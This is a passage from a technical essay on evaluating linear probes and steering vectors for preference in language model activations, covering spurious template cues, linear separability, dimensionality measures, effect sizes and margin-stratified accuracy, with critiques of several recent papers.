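Subtraction can leave a trace of the planted word even though both texts of a pair end in it, because an activation is not a sum of separate contributions from each word. The difference that "positive" and "negative" make to the activation can depend on whether "Banana" or "Shed" follows. Each planted word then has its own offset, but the correction subtracts only the average of the two, which leaves half of the gap between them in every pair. If the two offsets each have length 3 and are at right angles, the remainder has length 2.1, twice the length of the signal. This explanation is an inference from the geometry,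 but it fits the plots, in which the planted word forms the clearest grouping and sentiment a fainter one. Subtracting the averages separately for each planted word should have removed the remainder, but researchers can only do that for a difference they know about.

A second experiment used a more natural distractor, a randomly chosen opinion on each review from a character called Alice. The methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end, rather than an opinion. If so, the repeated template created a feature that looks like a belief.

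They also proved that the CCS objective cannot rule such features out. For any yes–no property of the questions, such as whether they end in "Banana", a probe satisfies both training conditions perfectly if it gives probability 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The proof shows only that such probes exist. The probe that training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

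CCS works without labels, but most preference probes are trained with them, and logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. A word planted at random appears equally often with right and wrong answers, so it averages out of a mean-difference direction. The planted-word results are therefore a direct threat only to preference research that looks for structure without labels, for example by taking the top principal component of the difference vectors. A labelled probe can still pick up any cue that correlates with the label, such as a one-sided template.

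### One context for both sides

A direction found with a shared template may work only with that template. Farquhar and colleagues tested three wordings on TruthfulQA. In each, the two texts of a pair differed only in whether they ended with "true" or "false". Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with the plain wording. It improved when they added an opening instruction telling a professor to take questions literally and avoid common myths, and also when they kept the instruction but removed the professor. The improvement was largest for the principal component and the clustering method. The differences between wordings were less systematic on other models. They argue that researchers have no principled way to know which wording reveals what the model knows, so choosing the one with the best score means using the labels after all.

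Some evidence suggests that probes can learn more than template wording. Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 wordings per dataset, and CCS accuracy varied less across them than the accuracy of the model's own answers, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1. The probes also transferred between tasks with different answer words, which a direction made only of template wording could not do. Those trained on Amazon reviews, with labels such as "Positive" and "Negative", averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. However, these probes learned from many wordings, with the offset of each one removed, so their success also reflects careful construction.

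Research on steering has had similarly mixed results. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and they often compute it as a mean difference over contrast pairs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested such vectors on prompts outside the data used to compute them. The vectors often generalised well, but for several concepts they failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. For some concepts, spurious biases also explained much of why steering worked on one input and not on another. The paper studies behaviours, but La Cava and Tagarelli use the same method for preference, so there is good reason to expect that a preference direction from one template will sometimes fail elsewhere.

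Changing the template does not always change a steering vector's effect much. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors from different types of prompt had similar average effects. With every type, between 29% and 43% of test samples moved in the opposite direction to the intended one, so a bad choice of template cannot be the main cause of the unreliability.

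The same paper reports that steering works better when a dataset's difference vectors agree in direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirms this, measuring agreement as the average cosine between the individual difference vectors and the resulting steering vector. Agreement is worth checking, but it is not evidence that a dataset isolates the right property, because a one-sided template makes the difference vectors agree by adding the same unwanted component to each. In the worked example, agreement falls from 1.00 with one template to 0.45 with nine unrelated templates and 0.35 with 36, while the mean direction gets closer to the preference signal, from 0.32 to 0.89.

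Successful steering does not settle the matter either. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) compared two ways of extracting a vector for traits such as politeness and formality. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers gave the steered texts similar trait scores. The researchers attribute this to directions that have no effect on later layers. If part of a vector does not affect the output, measuring outputs cannot show whether that part belongs there. Their mathematical argument for this is sound for small changes to the activations. The comparison is weaker evidence, because two nearly opposed vectors would also get equal scores if neither changed the text much.

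### A measured case of contamination

The offset of length 3 in the worked example was arbitrary. An experiment from October 2026 gives one measured value, although for topic rather than wording, and for steering concepts rather than preference. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can make a model include a given concept in its answers, such as references to islands. They sorted the example prompts into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mixture of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group.

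The researchers computed the steering direction as the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. On the skewed data, this direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. The steering score, which combines presence of the concept, fluency and relevance on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When the researchers used the topic labels to remove the topic direction, the score was 0.583, so contamination by topic accounts for the whole loss.

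Because the vector's cosine with the topic direction is 0.849, its cosine with any direction at right angles to the topic is at most 0.53. The topic component was therefore about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. That ratio is smaller than the 3 in the worked example, but it was enough to cut the score by 46%. It came from a skew in the subject matter of the examples, which someone reading through the pairs could easily overlook.

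Xenos and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no topic labels (also abbreviated CCS, but unrelated to contrast-consistent search). It looks for a small set of directions along which the target concept's activations vary widely but those of the other concepts do not, and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along them. On the skewed data, the filtered vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic and scored 0.543, 88% of its score on the balanced data.

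The filter would be less useful against a one-sided template. It identifies a direction as a nuisance when the other concepts also vary along it, as they do with topic. If the words "helpful assistant" appear only in the target examples, the other examples do not vary along that direction, and the filter treats the wording as part of the concept. A preference dataset with only chosen and rejected groups also lacks the additional concepts that the method relies on. In the researchers' tests, adding five to ten such concepts gave most of the benefit.

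### When removing the format removes the label

When a cue might explain a probe's success, the natural response is to remove the cue from the activations and probe again. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues did this for types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (June 2026). They tested the model Qwen3-14B on 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on the activation at the prompt's last token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

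The researchers suspected that the probe was detecting which benchmark each task came from. They fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the task's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was "entirely format-driven" and that no geometry specific to reasoning was left.

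The test cannot support the conclusion, though the suspicion is reasonable. Every deductive task came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so each benchmark corresponds to exactly one reasoning type. A regression on the benchmark therefore predicts, in effect, the average activation for each reasoning type. Subtracting those predictions gives all three groups the same average, and a logistic regression like the one in this study then can't do better than one that ignores the activations.

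Suppose a model has a component that takes the value 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction, whatever the format. The benchmark predicts that value perfectly, so the regression would remove it and the new probe would fall to chance. The probe would also fall to chance if the model represented only the format, so the result is not evidence for either possibility. The experiment does show that its design cannot separate format from reasoning. This undermines any claim that the original 100% accuracy reveals types of reasoning, and Sahoo and colleagues are right to warn other researchers about it, but it does not show that no real difference exists.

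They concede part of this in their limitations, writing that including the benchmark may remove genuine signal. They left a milder version, which would remove only the number of options and the response length, for future work. Their other checks suggest that this version might have given a different result. When they kept only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options did not separate those two. They also report that a classifier using only the number of options scored 33.3%, which looks like an error. Two options always mean αNLI, and guessing between the other two benchmarks would bring the total to about 67%.

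Two further experiments avoid the circularity. The first compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each type, and the closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time. That is nine points above chance, which is too large a gap to be luck over several hundred tasks, though the difference in reasoning may be small. The researchers treat the result as barely above chance. The second experiment steered the model from one type towards another. The steering vector restored correct answers on 40.0% of tasks that the model had got wrong, compared with 31.7% for random directions. The test included at most 15 tasks, so chance could easily explain that gap, but the test could also have missed a moderate effect.

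These results concern reasoning in one model and do not directly measure preference. But the design flaw applies fully to preference datasets labelled by source, because it comes from how labels correspond to sources. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, regressing out authorship would reduce a probe's accuracy to chance, whether the probe had learned quality or only the two models' habits.

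## Why such data make a representation look linear and low-dimensional

Researchers who conclude that preference is simple usually rely on one of four measurements: a probe's accuracy, whether a flat boundary separates the examples without error, the estimated number of dimensions the difference vectors occupy, or the distance between chosen and rejected responses. Easy pairs and repeated templates can make all four measurements suggest a simple representation, even if the model's representation of preference is complicated.

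### A wide margin hides a wrong direction

Suppose a model represents quality along a single direction. The difference vector of a pair is then a step of length m along that direction plus noise, where m is the pair's margin as it appears in the activations. The noise covers everything else that differs between the two responses, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s in every direction. Let c be the cosine between the probe's direction and the true one. The probe's score for the pair then has an average of c · m and a standard deviation of s (for a weight vector of length 1). The probe ranks the pair correctly when the score is positive, which happens with probability

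Φ(c · m / s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Cosine with the true direction | m/s = 0.5 | m/s = 1 | m/s = 2 | m/s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.0% | 59.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |

A probe with a cosine of 0.5 points 60 degrees away from the true direction. At m/s = 4 it still ranks 97.7% of pairs correctly, and few readers would suspect a problem. At m/s = 0.5 it scores 59.9%, while a perfect probe scores 69.1%. Extremely narrow margins don't distinguish good probes from bad ones either, because every probe then scores close to 50%. The gap between these two probes peaks at about 16 points, when m/s is near 1.4.

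The same percentages recur in the table because accuracy depends only on the product of c and m/s. A score of 97.7% could come from a perfectly aligned probe at m/s = 2, a half-aligned one at 4 or a quarter-aligned one at 8, so a researcher can't work out the alignment from the score without knowing the margin. Low scores are just as ambiguous, since the roughly 60% that probes reach on HH-RLHF could come from a perfectly aligned probe if m/s is only 0.25.

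*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on linear probes for steering, derives a related formula for a different kind of data. Its inputs follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary between the two classes, so many inputs lie close to the boundary. If the labels contain no errors, the formula reduces to 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the probe and the true direction. A probe that is 60 degrees off then scores only 66.7%, compared with 97.7% on the easy pairs. A misaligned probe's errors are on the examples near the boundary, which a dataset builder removes by keeping only clear-cut pairs.

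In the same paper, a probe was accurate even though its direction varied between refits. On Gemma-7B, logistic regression with a fixed penalty correctly classified the sentiment of 91.9% of new film-review sentences at its best layer. Gao and colleagues then refitted the probe 20 times at every layer, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data. Even at the layer where the directions agreed most, their average pairwise cosine was 0.82. The mean-difference directions from the same data were almost identical between refits, with an average cosine of 1.00, but were slightly less accurate (90.5%). A direction can therefore be stable without being the best, as happens when a template adds the same offset to every pair.

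The formula also assumes equal noise in all directions, which real activations don't have. When some directions are noisier than others, the most accurate probe gives less weight to the noisy ones. Its direction may then differ from the direction along which quality changes the activations, so a probe can reach the best possible accuracy without finding that direction.

### With few pairs, any labels are separable

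Linear separability is stricter than high accuracy because a flat boundary must put every example on the correct side. For difference vectors, it requires a weight vector w that gives every pair a positive score. Whether this is strong evidence of a linear representation depends on the number of pairs and dimensions.

Thomas Cover worked out the relationship in 1965. Take n vectors in D dimensions, and label each one positive or negative. There are 2ⁿ ways to do this. If the vectors are in general position, meaning that no D or fewer of them are linearly dependent, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

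2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, D−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For three vectors in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. When n is at most D, it gives all of them. The reason is that w has D adjustable numbers and each pair imposes one equation on its score, so there is always a solution that gives every pair whatever score the researcher wants. When n is exactly 2D, half of the labellings are separable.

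A labelling of preference pairs records which response in each pair is better, and it is separable if a single direction in the model's activations ranks every pair the same way. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, every labelling of 4,096 pairs is separable, so a researcher could label 4,000 pairs by coin toss and still find a direction that matches every label. About 98% of labellings are still separable at 8,000 pairs, but the share falls to 50% at 8,192 and about 1% at 8,400.

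Galatolo and Beloucif labelled 500 pairs for their probes. With that many pairs, the direction w is also far from unique. The pairs span at most 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the researcher can change w in at least 3,596 dimensions without affecting the score of any training pair. Kirin has 32,000 training pairs and 2,048 numbers per response. That is far too many pairs for random labels to be separable, so a perfect boundary there would have been a real finding.

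Easy pairs remain a problem in a large dataset, however. At m/s = 4, a perfectly aligned direction makes about 0.3 errors in 10,000 pairs on average. It has a 73% chance of making none, even if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the data. A one-sided template can also allow a single direction to classify every pair correctly, even without any difference in quality. If the template's offset is much larger than the noise, all the difference vectors lie on the same side of a boundary perpendicular to the offset.

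Gao and colleagues tested whether the training examples from six datasets were linearly separable at each of 28 layers. These datasets contain single labelled texts rather than preference pairs, but the same counting applies, with one more adjustable number for the intercept. They trained a linear support vector machine with very little penalty on large weights and counted a layer as separable if the classifier made no training errors. Of the 168 combinations of layer and dataset, 152 were separable. A perceptron, a simpler algorithm, found a perfect boundary in 144. The table lists the counts alongside the accuracy of their tuned probe on new examples, at the best layer in each of six models.

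| Dataset | Separable layers, out of 28 | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 28 | 89.6–96.5% |
| Cities (statements about cities) | 26 | 98.8–99.9% |
| STSA (film-review sentiment) | 26 | 93.2–94.8% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 26 | 74.1–79.0% |
| Common (general claims) | 24 | 71.6–74.6% |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 22 | 80.0–90.9% |

Cities, STSA and HateXplain have the same count, but accuracy on new examples ranges from 74.1% to 99.9%. On Common, a perfect boundary exists at 24 layers, but the probe gets more than a quarter of new examples wrong in every model. The paper does not name the model behind the counts, so the two columns may not match exactly, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much.

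Gao and colleagues call the test a diagnostic signal rather than proof, because some runs did not converge. That caution applies mainly to the 16 combinations that failed, since a run that stopped early could have missed a separating boundary. For the rest, a boundary with no training errors proves separability however the algorithm found it. The true number of separable combinations is therefore probably at least 152.

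Separability also makes the direction depend on the researcher's settings. Once a weight vector separates the data, doubling its length always lowers the logistic loss, so logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution. A penalty on large weights fixes this, but its strength then affects which of the many separating directions the researcher reports and how accurate that direction is. On Common, Gao and colleagues raised accuracy for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from 65.2% to 71.6% by tuning the penalty on validation data instead of fixing it in advance.

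### Responses that are bad in every way

To measure how many dimensions a set of difference vectors occupies, researchers can use the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction and k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions.

Suppose a model represents five qualities of a response, such as accuracy, relevance, clarity, courtesy and completeness, each along its own axis. Suppose also that the gaps between chosen and rejected responses have the same variance on each axis, and that the gaps on any two axes have correlation r. The first principal component then holds (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance, and the participation ratio is 5/(1 + 4r²).

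| Correlation between qualities | Share of the first component | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 1.2 |

The model has five separate axes in every row, and only the data change. A response such as "Pasta pasta mountain" is inaccurate, irrelevant, unclear and incomplete. If a dataset mixes responses like this with mildly flawed ones, the gaps on all five axes grow and shrink together from pair to pair, so the correlations are high and a researcher sees almost one dimension. Separating the axes requires pairs in which neither response is better on every quality, such as a rude but accurate answer against a polite but false one.

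If all the bad responses are about equally bad, the gaps vary little and the correlations may be low. The result then depends on whether the researcher subtracts the average difference vector before computing the variances. Suppose the five gaps vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the chosen response leads by an average of 3 on every quality. Without the subtraction, the first component again holds 92% of the variation, and the ratio is again 1.2. If the average lead is only 0.3, the ratio is 4.9. A large template offset also lowers the ratio if the average is not subtracted.

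Ratings of real responses fall between these extremes. In the datasets *HelpSteer* (2023) and its successor *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators scored each response on helpfulness and four other attributes. The table gives the correlation of each of the other four with helpfulness.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
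| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

These annotators treat correctness and helpfulness as almost the same thing, while verbosity is nearly unrelated to helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The four known correlations in each dataset are enough to set an upper limit on the participation ratio. For five scores with equal variance, the ratio is 25 divided by the sum of the squared entries of the correlation matrix. The known entries make that sum at least 7.5 for HelpSteer and 7.3 for HelpSteer2, so the ratio can be at most 3.3 and 3.4, respectively, whatever the other six correlations are. Some of the apparent simplicity therefore comes from how people judge responses, and a dataset builder could not remove it entirely.

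The fall in the correlation between coherence and helpfulness is a small example of how the choice of responses affects the result. *HelpSteer2* used stronger models, and most of their responses were coherent, so coherence did less to distinguish helpful responses from unhelpful ones. Adding incoherent responses would presumably have raised the correlation again.

A builder can also shrink the number of dimensions by pairing responses that are far apart in helpfulness. If the other attributes vary linearly with helpfulness, the more helpful response's average lead on each one is the helpfulness gap times that attribute's correlation with helpfulness. With the HelpSteer2 correlations, a helpfulness gap of 3 standard deviations gives average leads of 2.8 in correctness, 1.5 in coherence, 0.5 in complexity and 0.2 in verbosity. If the attributes are also related only through helpfulness, the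 uncorrected participation ratio falls from 3.6 for pairs with a gap of 0.5 to 1.6 for pairs with a gap of 3, with the same annotators and the same correlations between attributes.

These figures describe ratings, not activations. Difference vectors from a real model also contain variation unrelated to quality, such as the choice of examples or the order of the points, and this raises the ratio. The correlations may also be too high if annotators who liked a response tended to give it good marks for everything.

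### A large distance between groups that overlap

Galatolo and Beloucif report a Cohen's d of 2.63 to 3.75, which is much too large to be consistent with their probes' accuracy. If two groups follow normal distributions along one axis, the best cut-off classifies a fraction Φ(d/2) of individual responses correctly, and comparing two independent responses gives the right answer with probability Φ(d/√2).

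Along one axis, the reported d values would correspond to about 91–97% accuracy on single responses and 97–99.6% on pairs. But the probes ranked only 57.7% to 80.4% of pairs correctly, depending on the model and dataset, and their accuracy on single responses was 5 to 15 points lower. These pair scores correspond to a d of only about 0.3 to 1.2 along the probe's own axis.

The mismatch probably comes from how they extended the statistic to thousands of dimensions, for which they give no formula. They probably divided the distance between the two averages by the typical spread of a single dimension, rather than by the total spread over all dimensions. If they had used the total spread, a value of 2.63 would mean two groups with a clear gap between them, which their plots do not show.

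Such a statistic can be large even when there is no real difference between the groups. The average of n responses has a random error with variance s²/n in each dimension, so the gap between two such averages has variance 2s²/n. Over D dimensions, these errors add up to a distance of about √(2D/n) in units of s. With 2,048 dimensions and 500 responses in each group, that distance is 2.9, which is within the range that Galatolo and Beloucif report. Shuffling the labels and recomputing d would show how much of the reported value is due to chance. Galatolo and Beloucif shuffled the labels for their plots but report no shuffled value of d.

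A real difference can also produce a misleading value if it lies along a noisy direction. For example, the two averages might differ by three times the typical spread, along a direction where responses vary ten times as much as usual. Along that direction, d is only 0.3, and a cut-off would classify 56% of responses correctly.

Their own tests suggest that Cohen's d exaggerates the separation. For Llama 3.2 on UltraFeedback, a kernel test with 250 responses per group found no significant difference between chosen and rejected activations (p = 0.11), yet d was at least 2.63. A test on 500 responses would very probably have detected a gap that large along a single axis. Accuracy on new pairs is a better measure of separation, because accidental differences between the training groups do not help a probe classify responses outside its training data.

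### When every score is close to 100%

Accuracy on new examples stops distinguishing between cases once they all score near the top. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found this while studying OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at different stages of training. Wilam trained linear probes to recognise 164 Python constructs, such as the for loop. One set of prompts contained the construct, and the other contained the same word in a different role, such as "for" in a comment or string. Wilam tested the probes on versions of each construct that were absent from the training prompts, so they could not succeed by memorising a template.

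| Stage of training | Median accuracy | Median distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.653 | 3.2 |
| 4 billion tokens | 0.998 | 13.8 |
| 84 billion tokens | 0.999 | 16.5 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 0.999 | 14.8 |

At each of the three trained stages, between 145 and 148 of the 164 constructs had an accuracy of at least 0.99, so the scores were no use for ranking the constructs or the stages. Many of the contrasts were easy, since a probe could often succeed by detecting that a word was inside a string or a comment. But Wilam also tried a harder contrast between two genuine uses of the same word, such as "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension, and the median accuracy still reached 0.999 at the earliest trained stage.

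The model kept changing while the probe's accuracy hardly moved. The distance of test prompts from the probe's boundary (last column of the table, in the probe's own units) rose between the 4-billion and 84-billion stages for 128 of the 164 constructs and fell between the 84-billion and 2-trillion stages for 149. Wilam also switched off the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to a construct. This increased the model's error in predicting the next token more than switching off random neurons did, and the median difference across 16 constructs grew from 0.06 to 0.25 and then to 0.40 nats (a unit of prediction error). The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the model came to depend more on these neurons over this period.

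An easy dataset also gives researchers no good reason to choose one method over another. Gao and colleagues compared five ways of training a probe on the three-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Cities, the methods' scores at their best layers ranged from 99.4% to 99.7%. On Common, they ranged from 65.2% to 72.0%, and the lowest-scoring method was one of the top two on Cities.

A saturated score still has uses. The rise from 0.653 to 0.998 in Wilam's study shows that training made the contrast more readable than the model's architecture and the prompts alone did. A probe that ranks 99% of easy preference pairs correctly shows that the activations distinguish those good responses from those bad ones. A failure on such pairs is more informative than a success, since it suggests a faulty label, a bug or a poorly chosen layer. Researchers can therefore use easy pairs to check that an experiment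 works before moving on to pairs that could reveal how the model represents preference.

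## Accuracy split by the size of the margin

A probe's accuracy on a whole dataset averages over pairs with different margins, so it depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the probe. Margin-stratified evaluation removes this dependence by reporting accuracy separately for pairs with wide, medium and narrow margins.

Suppose a probe ranks 95% of wide-margin pairs correctly but only 55% of narrow-margin pairs. If 80% of the pairs in a dataset have wide margins, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%. If only 20% do, its overall accuracy is 63%. The 87% figure alone doesn't show that the probe does little better than chance on narrow-margin pairs.

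The mix can also determine which of two probes looks better. In the table, probe A is the one just described, and probe B scores 90% on wide margins and 65% on narrow ones.

| Share of wide-margin pairs | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 85% |
| 50% | 75% | 77.5% |
| 20% | 63% | 70% |

Galatolo and Beloucif's probes averaged 78% on Nectar and 59% on HH-RLHF. Probe A would get the same scores if wide-margin pairs made up 57.5% of Nectar and 10% of HH-RLHF. Margins alone could therefore produce the whole difference, although this calculation does not show that they did.

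### The procedure

1. Choose a measure of the margin that does not come from the model under test.
2. Fix the boundaries between the bins before computing any accuracy. A researcher who sets them afterwards can move borderline pairs until the fall in accuracy looks steep or disappears.
3. For each bin, report the accuracy, the number of pairs and a confidence interval.
4. State a mix of margins, such as one third in each bin, and average the bins' accuracies with those weights. Results from different datasets then refer to the same mix, provided that the bins mean the same thing in each.

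The intervals matter because the narrow bin is often small. If a test set has 800 wide-margin pairs and 200 narrow-margin pairs, probe A's 95% interval is about ±1.5 points for the wide bin and ±7 points for the narrow one, so its 55% on narrow margins is not significantly different from chance. A bin needs about 385 pairs before a score of 55% differs significantly from 50%. Reweighting cannot make up for missing pairs. If the researcher reweights these results to a mix with 80% narrow margins, the 63% score has an interval of ±5.5 points, three times as wide as the interval around the original 87%.

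The size of the drop in accuracy can also be compared with the difference in margins. In the model from the previous section, accuracy is Φ(c · m / s), where c is the probe's alignment with the true direction, m the margin in the activations and s the noise. An accuracy of 95% requires c · m / s to be 1.64, and 55% requires 0.13. If alignment and noise are the same in both bins, the wide margins must be 13 times as large as the narrow ones. If an outside judge finds them only three or four times as large, either the judge's scale is not proportional to distance in the activations, or something other than the margin differs between the bins. For example, the probe may rely on a cue that only the wide-margin pairs have, such as broken grammar, or the narrow-margin pairs may have more label errors.

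### Measures of the margin and how they fail

The most direct measure is stated strength, which is how much better annotators say the chosen response is. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, annotators mark the chosen response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators instead scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. Stated strength fails when annotators use the scale differently, since one annotator's "slightly" may be another's "significantly". Some annotators may also report how sure they are instead of how large the gap is.

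Agreement among annotators avoids the problem of personal scales, but it measures how consistently people choose a response rather than how much better that response is. If two answers differ by a single typo, nearly everyone may pick the clean one, even though the gap in quality is tiny. Agreement is also imprecise with few votes per pair. If 75% of people prefer response A, a sample of four annotators is unanimous 32% of the time and evenly split 21% of the time, so the same pair could land in the widest or the narrowest bin. If the same votes determine both the label and the bin, the narrowest bin necessarily has the least reliable labels. Using separate annotators for the label and the margin would at least prevent a chance error from affecting both.

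*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) compared such signals by using each to train reward models on MultiPref. Its method teaches a reward model to give larger score differences to stronger preferences. Using agreement as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Using stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Annotators' response time worked poorly, perhaps because they also had to fill in other fields. The paper attributes the weak result for stated strength partly to noise in self-reports. But the method could use stated strength only where an annotator had given different strength labels to different pairs, and the labels were unbalanced. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for agreement as a margin measure than against stated strength.

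A language model can also act as a judge and score both responses, and the difference between the scores is the margin. This costs little, but the judge may give a wide margin to pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare responses from MultiPref, with the option of declaring a tie. It chose a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8% of those where they disagreed. In another test, a judge scored answers to ambiguous requests. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Both are reasonable ways to handle an ambiguous request, so the gap of about 1.5 points reflects the judge's preference for one approach more than a difference in quality.

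A researcher can also train several reward models and treat a pair as narrow if they disagree about it, or average their score differences to get a margin. An ensemble corrects errors that vary between models, but not errors they share. If all the models were trained on data in which bulleted answers usually won, they will all score the bulleted answer higher by a wide margin. They may also disagree because a topic was rare in training, even though people would find the choice easy.

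In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 sort a sample of HH-RLHF pairs into four levels, from "negligibly better" to "distinctly superior". The pairs spread widely over the levels, but reward models' score differences on the same dataset clustered around zero. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models fail to separate good responses from bad ones. These distributions alone cannot establish that, because the scale of a reward model's scores is largely arbitrary. The differences could cluster near zero and still put the pairs in the same order as GPT-4. Correlating the score differences with GPT-4's levels, pair by pair, would be a better test.

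### Margins from the model's own activations

In *LEGEND*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025) compute margins directly from a language model's activations. They have a version of Llama-2-7B that follows instructions but lacks safety training answer harmful questions. They then prompt it with a template such as "I cannot answer that" to get harmless answers to the same questions. The mean difference between the two groups' activations gives the "safety direction". The margin of any new pair is the projection of its difference vector onto this direction. Feng and colleagues sort these margins into ten bins of equal size.

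They designed these margins for training reward models and report that accuracy at picking the harmless response improved by about two points. Using the margins to evaluate a probe on the same model would be circular. If v is the safety direction, the margin is v · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)), which is also the score that a mean-difference probe with direction v gives the pair. The probe is correct whenever this score is positive, so its accuracy would be 100% in every bin above zero and 0% in every bin below, even if v were a random direction.

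Ignoring the sign of the margin makes the circularity harder to notice. The narrow bin then contains the pairs whose responses the probe scores nearly equally. Low accuracy in that bin would show that the probe tends to be wrong when its scores are close, but it would not measure how close the responses are in quality. Two probes would also put different pairs in the narrow bin, so their results would not be comparable.

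The refusal template also appears on only one side of each pair, so the safety direction may partly measure how much a response resembles a refusal. A careful answer that explains a danger and suggests an alternative could then get a smaller margin than a curt refusal, even if people thought the careful answer was much better.

Milder forms of circularity are more common. A reward model built on the same base model as the probe, or trained on the same preference pairs, may make the same mistakes as the probe. Pairs that are easy for both would then fall into the wide bin and raise the probe's accuracy there.

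### Results by rating and by agreement

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model of the same name, reports the accuracy of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, by margin. Each pair had one of four preference ratings: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Accuracy was highest on the "significantly better" pairs and fell gradually as the two responses became more similar.

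The bins in this test did not come from the reward models, so the test is not circular. The reward models had also trained on data from the same collection effort, so unfamiliar data probably does not explain the fall in accuracy. But the lowest level includes pairs the annotators were unsure about, so some of the fall must come from unreliable labels. How much is unclear from the ratings alone.

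In a more recent comparison, Zhang and colleagues sort pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by annotator agreement. They report how strongly reward models favour one response, rather than how often the models are right. They trained one of their reward models to predict HelpSteer2's scores, and the table gives the average difference between that model's scores for the two responses.

| Type of pair | Average score difference |
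|---|---|
| Annotators agree on the better response | 1.57 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.86 |
| Annotators disagree | 1.22 |
| Some annotators significantly prefer each response | 1.34 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the differences on divided pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs, but for this reward model, the figure for all divided pairs is halfway between the figures for agreed pairs and ties. A direct test supports their conclusion better. They tried to identify strongly divided pairs by their small score differences, and measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller difference than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Chance would give 0.5, and the eight combinations of ordinary reward model and dataset gave between 0.40 and 0.49. Score differences from a reward model therefore can't replace asking several people. Reward models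 that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a range of possible scores did somewhat better, at up to 0.65.

### Two classes and three classes in MRMBench

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, varied the number of rating classes instead of sorting pairs by margin. Their benchmark, MRMBench, contains single responses rated on six qualities. For each quality, they trained a linear classifier to predict the rating from a reward model's final-layer activations. An easy version merges the ratings into two classes, and a hard version has three. For correctness, rated from 0 to 4, the easy version separates 0–2 from 3–4, and the hard version also separates 3 (mostly correct) from 4 (completely correct).

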